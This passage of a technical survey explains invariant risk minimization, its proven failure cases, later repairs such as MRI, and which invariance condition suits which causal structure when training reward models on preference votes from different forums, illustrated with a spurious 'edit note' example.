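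Goddard and Xiang's algorithm searches for a variable whose relation to the label is stable and for others from which to predict the label. It chooses the combination that minimizes estimated error in the target plus a penalty for instability. In simulations with a two-valued label and one stable effect, its accuracy averaged about 95%, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. The simulations suited the method because the labeling rule changed between domains while the effect remained stable. The search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

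In forum C, the same calculation with the note as the stable variable would go wrong. The first answer has the note in 30% of pairs where it is more accurate, which gives p = 0.25, but the true figure is 0.75. The roles can also be reversed, with accuracy as the stable variable and the note as the predictor. Among pairs in C where the first answer has the note, it is more accurate in 30%. Since accuracy agrees with the vote 75% of the time,

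0.30 = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × (1 − p),

and p = 0.1, which is correct. The algorithm would choose this option because its estimated error is only 10%, and it would indeed err on 10% of pairs in C, compared with 25% for accuracy alone.

But the resulting model predicts votes entirely from the note, so it is no closer to what readers in C care about. It also depends on accuracy having the same relation to the vote in the target forum as in A and B. Forum C′ has the same unlabeled data as C but A's voting pattern, so it violates that condition, and the model would err on 81% of pairs there.

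## Invariant risk minimization and the proofs of its limits

ICP needs measured variables, and the individual words of an answer are poor candidates because readers respond to something like accuracy, which depends on how all the words fit together. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about photographs in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, noting that causal relationships hold between the real objects rather than between pixels.

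A language model's internal features are closer to such concepts, but one feature often mixes several of them. Suppose a model represents the edit-note example with the features X1 + X2 and X1 − X2. Alone or together, they predict the vote differently in forums A and B, so ICP would reject every set except the empty one. Yet half their sum is X1, which stands for accuracy. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can find such combinations because it learns the features and enforces their invariance in the same training run.

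### The objective

IRM divides a network into two parts. A representation Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in domain e, the objective is

min over Φ and w: sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over the training domains,

subject to the condition that in every training domain, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w. Without the condition, this would be ordinary training. The condition rules out the note as a feature in the edit-note example, because the note is more reliable in A than in B and no single classifier is best in both.

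For squared error and for the logistic loss of reward models, the condition means that the average label for a given value of the features is the same in every domain where that value occurs. ICP requires the label's whole distribution to be the same. The two requirements are equivalent for a vote with two outcomes, but IRM's is weaker for numerical ratings. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y equals its cause plus noise, and the variance of the noise is 10 in one domain and 20 in another. ICP rejects the true cause because the errors have different distributions, while IRM accepts it because the average of Y for a given value of the cause is the same in both domains.

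With votes from A and B, three kinds of feature satisfy IRM's condition: a constant, accuracy alone, and whether accuracy and the note agree. The constant and the agreement feature don't help predict who won, so accuracy alone has the lowest loss. If the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and vote, IRM learns 0.5 × X1, because the average vote is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 when the first answer is more accurate. Its loss is 0.375 in A, B and C, while ordinary training has a loss of 0.985 in C. With the Bradley-Terry loss, IRM learns 1.10 × X1.

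Like the rule of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, IRM picks the invariant features that predict best, so it avoids ICP's empty result but lacks ICP's guarantee. Because IRM uses only invariant features, its loss in the training forums is higher than that of ordinary training, which uses the note to reach 0.17 in A and 0.27 in B.

A developer could not get the same result by giving the forums different weights, or by training for the worst forum instead of the average one. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, training for the worst domain amounts to ordinary training on some weighted mixture of the domains. In every mixture of A and B, the note agrees with the vote in 80 to 90% of pairs, so the model would still follow the note.

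### From the objective to a penalty

The objective is hard to minimize because it contains one training problem inside another. Checking a candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in each domain, and every change to Φ changes those classifiers.

Arjovsky and colleagues measure how far w is from satisfying the equations that define the best classifier in each domain. They show that directly penalizing the distance between w and that classifier doesn't work well. Suppose Φ passes on X2 multiplied by a small number c. As c shrinks toward zero, the best classifier's weight on that feature grows to compensate, so the distance penalty doesn't fall smoothly as the representation approaches the right one.

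That leaves another loophole, since the network can make this penalty as small as it likes by shrinking the features and enlarging w to match, without changing any prediction. They close it by fixing w at the number 1 and letting Φ produce the prediction itself. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

min over Φ: sum over training domains of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

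R_e(Φ) is the ordinary loss in domain e. In a reward model, Φ would be the difference between the two answers' scores. Multiplying Φ by w scales all these differences by the same factor, and the slope measures how the loss changes with w. The slope is zero when no small change of scale would reduce the loss. Squaring it penalizes both underconfident and overconfident predictions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

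With squared loss, the ordinary model trained on A and B predicts 0.29 × X1 + 0.60 × X2. Its predictions are slightly too small in magnitude for A, where multiplying them by 1.07 would lower the loss, and too large for B, where the best factor is 0.92. The slope of the loss with respect to this factor, measured at a factor of 1, is −0.042 in A and +0.042 in B. For a model that predicts 0.5 × X1, both slopes are zero.

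These slopes are small, and squaring them makes them smaller. Summed over the two forums, the ordinary model has a loss of 0.44 and a penalty of 0.0036 × λ, while the accuracy-only model has a loss of 0.75 and no penalty. So λ must exceed about 87 before IRMv1 ranks the accuracy-only model above the ordinary one. A developer who chose λ by checking predictions on new pairs from A and B would set it to zero.

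### Colored MNIST and the linear theorem

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues made a dataset called Colored MNIST from pictures of handwritten digits. They labeled each image by whether its digit was 0–4 or 5–9, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They colored each image red or green so that the color matched the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The edit-note example uses the same probabilities.

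| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a network that never saw the colors. But Kamath and colleagues point out that the original team tried random settings for IRMv1 and chose among the resulting networks partly by their accuracy in the test domain, which is impossible when the target domain has no labels.

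Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a theorem for linear models. It assumes that the label is a weighted sum of hidden causes plus noise that is independent of them, and that the data show only a linear mixture of these causes with other variables. Let d be the number of observed dimensions and r the number that the representation keeps. If at least d − r + d/r training domains differ enough from one another, a representation that is invariant across them is invariant across all domains with the same causal rule. Unlike ICP's theorem, it does not require normally distributed data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

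The theorem requires a discouraging number of domains. The language model in Wu and Choudhury's experiments has 2,048 features. A linear representation that kept half of them would need 1,026 domains, but the Stanford Human Preferences data have only 18 forums. Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks. The theorem doesn't cover the edit-note example either, because a randomly flipped vote is not a sum of a cause and independent noise.

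### When the penalty accepts the note

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail with two features and two training domains, even with unlimited data. Suppose readers are better judges than in forums A and B, so that accuracy agrees with the vote in 90% of pairs. The note agrees with the vote in 80% of pairs in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. This case looks easier than the original example because accuracy is now the best single predictor in both training domains. The table gives half the squared error, with λ large enough to force IRMv1's penalty to zero.

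| Method | Prediction | Loss, 80% domain | Loss, 75% domain | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 × X1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.63 × X1 + 0.33 × X2 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the note more than ordinary training does, and a larger λ increases that reliance. This happens because IRMv1 fixes w at a single number. In the exact objective, the classifier can adjust its prediction for each value of the features separately. In IRMv1, the classifier can only rescale all predictions together, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

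When the more accurate answer also has the note, the IRMv1 solution here predicts 0.96, but the true average vote is 0.95 in the first domain and 0.93 in the second. When the other answer has the note, it predicts 0.29, but the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The prediction is too high in the first case and too low in the second, and these errors balance exactly within each domain. Multiplying the predictions by a common factor would not improve them, so the penalty is zero even though the relation between prediction and vote differs between the domains.

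Adding more domains of the same kind would not expose the false solution. The slope in each domain is a constant plus a multiple of the rate at which the note disagrees with the vote, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at every rate. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 still yields this solution with any number of training domains, as long as the note agrees with the vote in more than 72% of pairs in every domain.

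Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out exactly when such solutions exist. Let a be the average of X1 × Y, which is 0.8 here. If a linear predictor w1 × X1 + w2 × X2 has zero slope in two domains where the note's reliability differs, subtracting one condition from the other gives 2 × a × w1 × w2 = w2. So either w2 is zero, as it should be, or w1 = 1/(2a). In the second case

w2² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²),

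which is positive only if a² is greater than 1/2. That requires accuracy to agree with the vote in more than 85.4% of pairs (or in fewer than 14.6%). The original edit-note example, at 75%, escapes the problem, and so does Colored MNIST. The better the causal feature predicts the label, the more likely it is that IRMv1 will accept a false solution.

Changing the loss moves the threshold but does not remove it. With logistic loss, which reward models use, false solutions appear when accuracy agrees with the vote in more than about 92% of pairs. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which accuracy agrees with the vote 95% of the time, and the note 90% and 80%. The correct solution is 2.94 × X1, but IRMv1 selects 2.94 × X1 + 2.04 × X2, which also puts weight on the note. Individual human votes are rarely this predictable, but labels from a majority of annotators on easy questions, or from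 another model, could be.

In the 90% example, all three methods pick the same winner for every pair, so an accuracy test would show no difference between them. The difference would matter in reinforcement learning, where any positive weight on the note rewards a language model for adding one.

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on images with the same probabilities, repeating each experiment 100 times with random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly had a lower test loss than ordinary training. On the version with 90% agreement, the two did about equally well. IRMv1 did better there than the theory predicts, perhaps because real training doesn't find the exact minimum. Even on the original task, the network that best minimized IRMv1's objective on the training domains had a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

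### What the exact objective cannot do

A better penalty would remove these false solutions, but the exact objective has other problems, the first of which is limited data. Suppose accuracy agrees with the vote in 75% of all pairs in each of three domains, but in the sampled pairs the rates are 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. Then not even accuracy is exactly invariant in the samples. When Kamath and colleagues made small changes of this kind, the only solution that satisfied the strict form of the penalty was to predict zero for every pair. The penalty therefore needs some tolerance, which a finite λ provides. But as λ increased, IRMv1 also switched abruptly to predicting zero. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ should grow with the amount of data, but nobody has worked out how fast.

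Several features can also be exactly invariant, and IRM may pick the wrong one. In another of their examples, two features each have a stable relation to the vote when used alone, but not when used together. One could be clarity and the other whether an answer cites a source. Clarity gives a loss of 0.47 in every domain. Citations give a loss between 0.455 and 0.5, depending on how often exactly one of the two answers has them. If the answers differ in citations unusually often in all the training domains, IRM chooses citations, and in the worst new domain it does no better than a constant prediction. Because both features are invariant, a stricter requirement that the vote be invariant given the features would not correct the choice.

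In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) work out how many domains the exact IRM objective needs. In their model, the label shifts the averages of two groups of normally distributed features. The shift is the same in every domain for the causal group but varies between domains for the spurious group. If the data are a linear mixture of these features and the network is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more domains than spurious dimensions. If the number of domains is equal or smaller, the solution with the lowest loss always uses spurious features.

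An example with two spurious features and two domains shows why. Suppose thank-you notes and emoji both accompany winning answers, with an average shift of 2 for notes and 1 for emoji in the first forum, and 1 for notes and 2 for emoji in the second. Either feature alone would fail IRM's test. But their sum shifts by 3 in both forums, and if the features vary equally around their averages, the best weight on the sum is the same in each. The sum therefore passes the test, and using it improves prediction in both forums. It would fail if a third forum were added in which both shifts are 1, because the sum would shift by only 2 there.

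In general, each additional domain removes one such combination. With s spurious dimensions, removing them all takes s + 1 domains, so the 18 Stanford forums could rule out at most 17 dimensions. This condition is weaker than the one in the original theorem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that it is necessary in their model. With too few domains, IRM may even accept a predictor that uses only spurious features and makes fewer errors in the training domains than the best invariant one. The edit-note example has one spurious dimension and two domains, which would satisfy the condition if its features were normally distributed. But its features take only two values, so the false solutions of Kamath and colleagues can exist with any number of domains.

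For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. They then construct a predictor that uses only causal features inside the balls and, outside them, uses all features exactly as an ordinary model would. With s spurious dimensions and balls of a suitable size, the share of training examples outside is at most e^(−s/8), or about four in a million for 100 dimensions.

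IRM's penalty on this predictor is tiny because the penalty depends on those few examples. A developer would need an enormous sample to distinguish the predictor from the best invariant one. But in a sufficiently different domain, almost all examples fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the spurious features are strong enough and their relation to the label reverses, it can be wrong on more than 97% of examples.

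This proves that a bad solution exists, though gradient descent may not find it. But nothing in the objective favors the good solution over the bad one, and a large network could represent either. The construction also depends on new domains having little overlap with the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training domains covered all the possibilities, ordinary training would work about as well. That claim seems too strong for the edit-note example, where A, B and C contain the same four combinations of features and exact IRM still beats ordinary training by a wide margin.

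Overlap alone doesn't guarantee that an invariance will continue to hold. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous range of domains in which accuracy is equally reliable throughout the first quarter and less reliable after that. Even infinitely many training domains from the first quarter wouldn't reveal the change. They rule this out by assuming that the probabilities vary analytically, which roughly means that their behavior in any one region determines it everywhere else. Under that assumption, and with finitely many feature values, almost any two domains are enough for the exact objective. For IRMv1, their proof requires a continuous range of training domains.

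### Repairs

Several later methods replace or supplement the penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from the fact that no choice of λ could make IRMv1 choose the correct solution in the 90% example, because the false solution also has a penalty of zero and has a lower loss in both training domains. They also minimize the variance of the loss across domains, which is zero for the correct solution, with a loss of 0.18 in both, and positive for the false one, with losses of 0.15 and 0.17. They prove that this addition leaves only the predictors that exact IRM would accept in every version of the two-feature problem. Their method also adjusts the weights of the three goals during training, which reduces the need to tune them by hand.

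The variance term assumes that the right predictor does equally well in every domain, an assumption IRM avoids. If the annotators in one domain are more careless, a response's accuracy will predict their votes less well, and the variance term will penalize a predictor that relies on accuracy. The term also does not reduce the number of domains required. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes this variance.

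IRM requires the average label for a given prediction to be the same in every domain. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse this condition. Their method, MRI, requires the average prediction for a given label to be the same, which is a mild form of conditional matching. In practice, MRI compares the average of prediction × label across domains. For a predictor w1 × X1 + w2 × X2, this average is 0.5 × w1 + 0.8 × w2 in forum A and 0.5 × w1 + 0.6 × w2 in forum B. These are equal only if w2 is zero, so MRI excludes the note. It would still do so if accuracy agreed with the vote 90% of the time.

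For linear models, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI eliminates all spurious features if there are more domains than spurious dimensions and the domains are varied enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem requires the same number of domains but also assumes that the features are normally distributed. On Colored MNIST, MRI reached 63% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 23% for IRMv1, whose predictions had mostly collapsed to near zero. A more stable optimization method raised IRMv1 to 66% and MRI to 65%, so much of IRMv1's low accuracy on this task came from the optimizer. On a second image task, in which texture was the spurious cue, MRI led IRMv1 by 9 points even with the more stable optimizer.

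Unlike exact IRM, MRI assumes that the labels and the causal features have the same distribution in every domain. If half the pairs in forum B contained two equally accurate answers, with X1 = 0, the average there would be 0.25 × w1 + 0.6 × w2. Matching the average in A would then require w2 = −1.25 × w1, so MRI would rule out accuracy on its own and allow it only with a large negative weight on the note. Exact IRM would still allow accuracy, because a more accurate answer would still win 75% of the time.

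Kartik Ahuja and colleagues addressed a gap in IRM's exact objective in 2021. As *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) explains, they add an information bottleneck, a constraint on how much information the features carry, for cases where the causal features determine the label completely. If the more accurate answer always won, for example, accuracy and the note together would predict the vote perfectly in every domain, so IRM's objective would not rule out using the note. The bottleneck favors features that leave it out. Human votes are usually too noisy for this case to arise, though it could with labels from an automatic checker. In Huh and Baidya's texture task, the bottleneck method did significantly worse than MRI.

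Researchers are still trying to fix the penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and tends to overfit to a small number of training domains. It proposes extrapolating the penalty to data distributions beyond those in the training set, to simulate more varied domains. IRMv1 can still be useful under suitable conditions. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) kept a language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, and IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine of their tests with reversed cues.

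### Who chooses the domains

All these methods require data that is already divided into domains, but preference datasets often don't record which forum or group of annotators each comparison came from. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a 2022 method that uses additional information about each example to learn the division and the invariant features together.

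The division determines which features count as invariant. Lopez-Paz, who helped invent IRM, still defends its principle in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), where he argues that one should judge a statement's truth by its invariance across "relevant transformations of the environment". Someone has to decide which transformations are relevant. Arjovsky and colleagues warned in the original paper that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance one is looking for.

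Forum A alone shows this. If we split its pairs by whether the winner has the note, the note agrees with the vote in 100% of one part and none of the other, while accuracy agrees in 75% of each, so exact IRM would keep accuracy. If we instead split the same pairs by whether the more accurate answer won, accuracy agrees with the vote in 100% of one part and none of the other, while the note agrees in 90% of each, so exact IRM would keep the note.

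## Which kind of invariance fits which causal structure

Marginal matching, conditional matching, ICP and IRM all look for features that stay the same across domains, but they differ in what has to stay the same. On some data, one method keeps the feature that another throws out. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, showed that which requirement is justified depends on whether the text influenced the label or the label influenced the text, which often can't be determined from the data alone.

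### Three structures, three conditions

The main example is a neural network that 11 clinics in Thailand used to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It worked better in some clinics than in others, possibly because of differences in room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. None of these causes the disease, but if staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor sight, brightness will predict the disease, and more strongly in some clinics than in others.

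Wang and Veitch generalize from this case. Let Z be a property, such as lighting, that affects the input but not the label. Z still predicts the label because some unobserved factor U influences both, directly or through other features. The domains differ only in the distribution of U, so the association between Z and the label can change between domains while every causal relationship stays the same. A good model would use only the part of the input that Z does not affect, which would make it counterfactually invariant to Z.

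They prove that just three causal structures fit this description. Each implies a condition that the features of any counterfactually invariant model must meet:

| Structure | Example | Condition on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label influences the relevant features | Eye disease damages blood vessels that the photograph shows | Same distribution in every domain for each label (conditional matching) |
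| Confounded outcome: the relevant features influence the label, and so does U | Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful | Same distribution in every domain (marginal matching) |
| Confounded descendant: U influences the relevant features, which influence the label | Doctors predict a disease from tests that reflect its causes and effects | Same label distribution in every domain, given the features (invariant prediction) |

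The disease damages blood vessels in the same way at all the eye clinics. The same share of sick patients therefore has visible damage at each clinic, even if some clinics see more sick patients.

In the review example, Z is how upbeat the writer is. People who read and write book reviews may be more cheerful than people who read and write electronics reviews, and cheerful readers may call more reviews helpful. An upbeat tone then correlates with helpful votes without causing them. The community's mood doesn't affect the features that do cause helpful votes, such as detail, so these are equally common in both communities.

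In the medical example, hospitals serve different populations, so the causes of the disease are more common in some hospitals than in others. The causes still affect the disease in the same way at every hospital, which is the assumption behind ICP and IRM.

These conditions can rule out a set of features but can't confirm that it is right, as the edit-note example shows. The percentages are for forums A, B and C, in that order.

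| | Accuracy | Edit note |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs where the feature favors the first answer | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| The same share among pairs that the first answer won | 75%, 75%, 75% | 90%, 80%, 10% |
| First answer's win rate when the feature favors it | 75%, 75%, 75% | 90%, 80%, 10% |

Accuracy meets all three conditions. The note meets only the marginal one, so marginal matching doesn't require removing it. The last two rows are identical because the votes and both features split evenly. With data this symmetrical, we can't tell whether accuracy influences the vote or the vote influences accuracy, but the direction doesn't affect the choice between conditional matching and invariant prediction.

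### The wrong condition

The choice matters when the shares are unequal. Suppose again that people rate single answers as good or bad, that their ratings agree with accuracy 75% of the time, and that 70% of answers are accurate in forum A but 30% in B. This time, suppose 90% of well-rated answers and 10% of badly rated ones carry the note in both forums.

| | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Note in A | Note in B |
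|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with the feature | 70% | 30% | 58% | 42% |
| Share of well-rated answers with the feature | 88% | 56% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of good ratings among answers with the feature | 75% | 75% | 93% | 86% |

Conditional matching keeps the note and discards accuracy, even though accuracy causes the ratings. ICP returns accuracy alone. Ordinary training would use both, so conditional matching makes the model more dependent on the note than it would have been without any attempt at invariance. Wang and Veitch warn of this in general: a condition that doesn't fit the causal structure can increase reliance on spurious cues. (Exact IRM would also use both features here, because together they predict ratings equally well in A and B. Only a forum where writers used notes differently could expose the problem.)

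IRM has the opposite weakness. Wang and Veitch show this on the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, where X1 stands for the digit's shape and X2 for its color. They drew the label first and derived both features from it. X1 agreed with the label 75% of the time in every domain, while X2 agreed with it 80 to 95% of the time in the four training domains and 10% in the test domain. They then changed only the share of positive labels, which looks harmless, setting it to 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% in the training domains.

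That was enough to make IRM fail. When X1 is +1, the label is positive 25% of the time in the domain with the fewest positive labels and 96% in the domain with the most. No single predictor based on X1 is best in both, so IRM's condition excludes X1, the feature it should find. The model that IRMv1 learned predicted a positive label only when both features were positive. Its outputs imply an accuracy of 42.5% in the test domain, compared with 75% for X1 alone.

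The remedy is to weight the examples so that both labels count equally in every domain before applying IRM. With these weights, the model ignored color almost completely and reached 75%. Many developers routinely balance labels this way, often without reporting it. Wang and Veitch object that the weighting changes the causal structure the method assumes.

A second experiment, in which X1 influenced the label, showed why. Plain IRMv1 found X1, but the weighted version predicted zero for everything. Weighting had lowered the agreement between X1 and the label from 75% to 61% in two of the domains and 72% in the other two, so the relationship was no longer invariant.

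The problem can arise with ratings of single answers, but not with randomly ordered comparisons, because there the first answer wins half the time in every domain. In the anticausal case, the damage to a model with the right features is limited. If the share of positive labels rises from 50% to 60%, each example counts at most 1.2 times as much as before, so the average loss can rise by at most 20%.

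### The case for marginal matching

Marginal matching fails on the edit note, but for confounded outcomes it is the only one of the three conditions that follows from the causal structure. Preference data often have some of that structure, because the text comes before the label and a community's writers resemble its judges. Marginal matching also suits the translation task on which Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL. Translating a post into Korean changes its language but hardly changes how accurate or relevant it is, so the features that matter should be about equally common in both languages.

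A model with the right features may still fail in a new domain. Suppose half of book reviews and half of electronics reviews are detailed. Book readers find 80% of detailed reviews and 40% of short ones helpful. Electronics readers, who are in more of a hurry, find 30% of detailed reviews and 60% of short ones helpful. Detail influences the votes in both domains and meets the marginal condition, but a model trained on books would rank electronics reviews in the wrong order. Wang and Veitch regard this as a fundamental limit for confounded outcomes, because there may be no predictor that is stable across domains, however well the features match. An exception is possible if U's effect adds to that of the text. In a Bradley-Terry comparison, for instance, a cheerful mood that raised both answers' scores equally would cancel out.

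*Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) proves that marginal matching can work for anticausal data. It studies linear models that predict a numerical label when the domains differ by shifts in the variables' averages. The matching method it analyzes requires the model's predictions to have the same average in the source and the target. Three of its examples, with results given as mean squared errors, show how much depends on the causal structure.

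| Example | Source labels only: source → target | With matching: source → target |
|---|---|---|
| Features cause the label | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.33 → 16.33 |
| Label causes the features, average label unchanged | 0.04 → 2.60 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Label causes the features, average label changed | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 4.07 |

When the features cause the label, a shift in the features also shifts the label, here by 4 on average. Matching prevents the predictions from shifting with the label, and the resulting error of 4 adds 16 to the squared error. Likewise, in the last example, the average label shifts by 2 and the squared error grows by 4.

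Matching works in the middle example. Chen and Bühlmann prove that under these conditions the matched model has exactly the same error in the target as in the source, so a developer could learn the target error from the source error, without target labels. The error from ordinary training grows with the square of the shift, whereas matching loses only one direction in the feature space, which is negligible when there are many. With several labeled sources, the developer can match each to the target separately and keep the model with the lowest source error.

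The type of matching has to suit the type of shift. For the middle example, Chen and Bühlmann constructed a variant that matches the features' absolute values. Its error was 0.04 in the source but 0.67 in the target, worse than the 0.20 from always predicting the same number. Matching averages does nothing if only the features' spread differs between domains.

Comparisons in random order satisfy one requirement of the theorem, because the average label never changes. The theorem also requires the label's influence on each feature to stay fixed, and the edit note violates this because the vote's influence on it is reversed in forum C.

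Unlabeled data can't always show which kind of shift has occurred. In another of Chen and Bühlmann's examples, the only feature is twice the label plus noise, and its average in the target is 3. The average label could be 1.5, with no shift in the feature itself, or 0, with the feature shifted by 3. The feature data fit both explanations equally well, much as the unlabeled answers from forums C and C′ were identical.

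### Matching separately for each label

Conditional matching between forums A and C would reject the note, which favors the winner in 90% of pairs in A but only 10% in C. It would keep accuracy, which favors the winner in 75% of pairs in both forums. But computing these percentages requires the votes from C, and marginal matching was attractive because it doesn't need them.

If a developer instead labeled the pairs in C with predictions from the model trained on forum A, conditional matching would reinforce that model's error. The model predicts that the answer with the note wins, so the note agrees with the predicted label in 100% of pairs in C, close to the 90% in A. Accuracy agrees with the predicted label in only 30% of pairs in C, compared with 75% in A. Conditional matching would therefore favor the note over accuracy.

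In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Remi Tachet des Combes and colleagues use a model's guesses more cautiously, only to estimate how common each label is in the target. They assume that, given the label, some features have the same distribution in both domains, and they correct the estimate using the model's error rates on the source data. Suppose a classifier labels 75% of good source answers and 25% of bad ones as good. If it labels 35% of target answers as good, the true share of good answers must be 20%, because 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Their method then weights the source examples to match the estimated target shares before matching the features.

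This weighting helps when the domains differ only in how common each label is. In the ratings example, accuracy influences the label, so weighting is not enough. Giving forum A's answers B's share of good ratings lowers the share of accurate answers from 70% to 61%. B's share is 30%, so exact matching would still discard accuracy. The method suits digit recognition better. On 100 digit-recognition tasks with unequal label shares, it beat plain adversarial matching every time, by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Using the true label shares would have raised the gain to 8.1 points, so the estimated shares were fairly good.

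Weighting doesn't help with the edit note either. A classifier that follows the note correctly predicts that the first answer wins half the time in C, so every weight is 1 and the method matches the features as it would without weighting. One of the paper's theorems guarantees that weighted matching also aligns the features label by label, but the note breaks the theorem's assumption that the labels occupy separate regions of the feature space, with the same regions in both domains.

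A developer with votes from both A and B can do better by matching feature distributions between those two forums conditional on the vote. The note favors the winner in 90% of pairs in one forum and 80% in the other, so conditional matching rejects the note without any votes from C. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses the unlabeled target data. Its method first finds features that are conditionally invariant across the labeled sources, then matches the joint distribution of these and any further features between source and target. In the edit-note example, accuracy and the note agree in 70% of pairs in A but 30% in C, so their joint distributions differ and the method would not add the note.

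Features of this kind can also expose a bad model before anyone collects target labels. A model that follows the note disagrees with accuracy on 70% of pairs in C, and one of the two must be wrong on each of those pairs. If accuracy is wrong on 25% of pairs in C, as it is in A and B, the model must be wrong on at least 45%. Its actual error rate is 90%, but 45% is already a clear warning. This assumes accuracy is as reliable in C as in the labeled forums, which would be false in C′.

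Conditional matching can fail even with plenty of labels, as Mahajan and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose an answer is good if its quality is at least 0, and the model sees two numbers: the quality plus an offset that depends on the domain, and the offset itself. Subtracting the second from the first gives the quality exactly. The offset is 1 in the first training domain and 2 in the second. Good answers have qualities spread evenly from 1 to 3 in the first domain and from 0 to 2 in the second, so their quality plus offset runs from 2 to 4 in both. For bad answers, the offset also cancels the difference in quality between domains, and the sum runs from −1 to 1 in both.

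The uncorrected number therefore passes the conditional test, and a threshold of 1.5 separates good answers from bad ones perfectly in training. True quality fails the test because good answers were better in the first domain than in the second. In a new domain where the offset is 0 and good answers range from 0 to 2, three quarters of the good answers fall below the threshold, and accuracy drops to 62.5%.

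Mahajan and colleagues prove that conditional matching avoids this problem if the stable feature's distribution given the label is the same in every domain. Trained networks may still fail when this condition holds. It held in the paper's experiment with one simple spurious cue and one complicated stable feature, yet three kinds of conditional matching reached only 55.9%, 58.9% and 64.7% accuracy in the target domain, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. The researchers suspect the networks learned the simple cue first and then adjusted it just enough to satisfy the matching penalty.

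### Which structure do preference data have?

In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) treat the answers as a treatment and the preference as its outcome, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do, but they class the prompt as a possible confounder. On this view, the text comes before the label and influences it, which rules out the anticausal structure. They add that some answers are more likely than others to reach an annotator, and that ignoring this selection makes causal effects harder to identify.

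The picture seems right for paid comparisons, because the answers are fixed before an annotator sees them. Which condition applies then depends on how the domains differ. Suppose one pool of annotators judges randomly assigned prompts, and the domains differ in which language model wrote the answers. A newer model may be both more accurate and wordier, so length predicts the label even if no annotator cares about length. This is the confounded-descendant structure, so invariant prediction is appropriate, and marginal matching would discard accuracy along with length. But if annotators write their own prompts, their interests can influence both the text and the judgment, so the data look more like the review example.

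On a forum, the community that reads the answers also writes them, so shared tastes can influence both the style and the votes. This again suggests a confounded outcome. Thank-you notes are an effect of the vote, and all three structures allow such effects. The forums in the edit-note example are simpler than most real ones, because their readers all respond to accuracy in the same way.

A rating can be an effect of the text or a cause of it. When a reader scores someone else's answer, the text causes the rating, as it does with a paid annotator. But a customer who gives a product two stars usually formed that opinion before writing the review, so *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies predicting a reviewer's sentiment as anticausal. It also notes that for some language tasks the direction depends on how the researchers collected the data. *Causality for Natural Language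 Processing* (2025) sorts individual reviews by whether the sentiment shaped the text or the reverse, using a psychological finding that people judge an experience mainly by its peak and its end.

Some preference data are anticausal by design. The pseudo-labeling method that Karouzos and colleagues tested labels a larger model's answer as better regardless of its content. The label exists before the text, so conditional matching is the natural choice. If a developer pools such data with forum votes and paid comparisons, no single invariance condition fits the whole dataset. Chen and Bühlmann leave open the general problem of adapting to a target when some features cause the label and others are effects of it, though they have a partial solution for cases where the causes are already known.

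All three conditions also assume that Z does not affect the label. Affirming a user's bad behavior raises the ratings people give, so it is a cause of the label, and an ideal invariant model would keep it.

The table summarizes what each method needs and how it tends to go wrong.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
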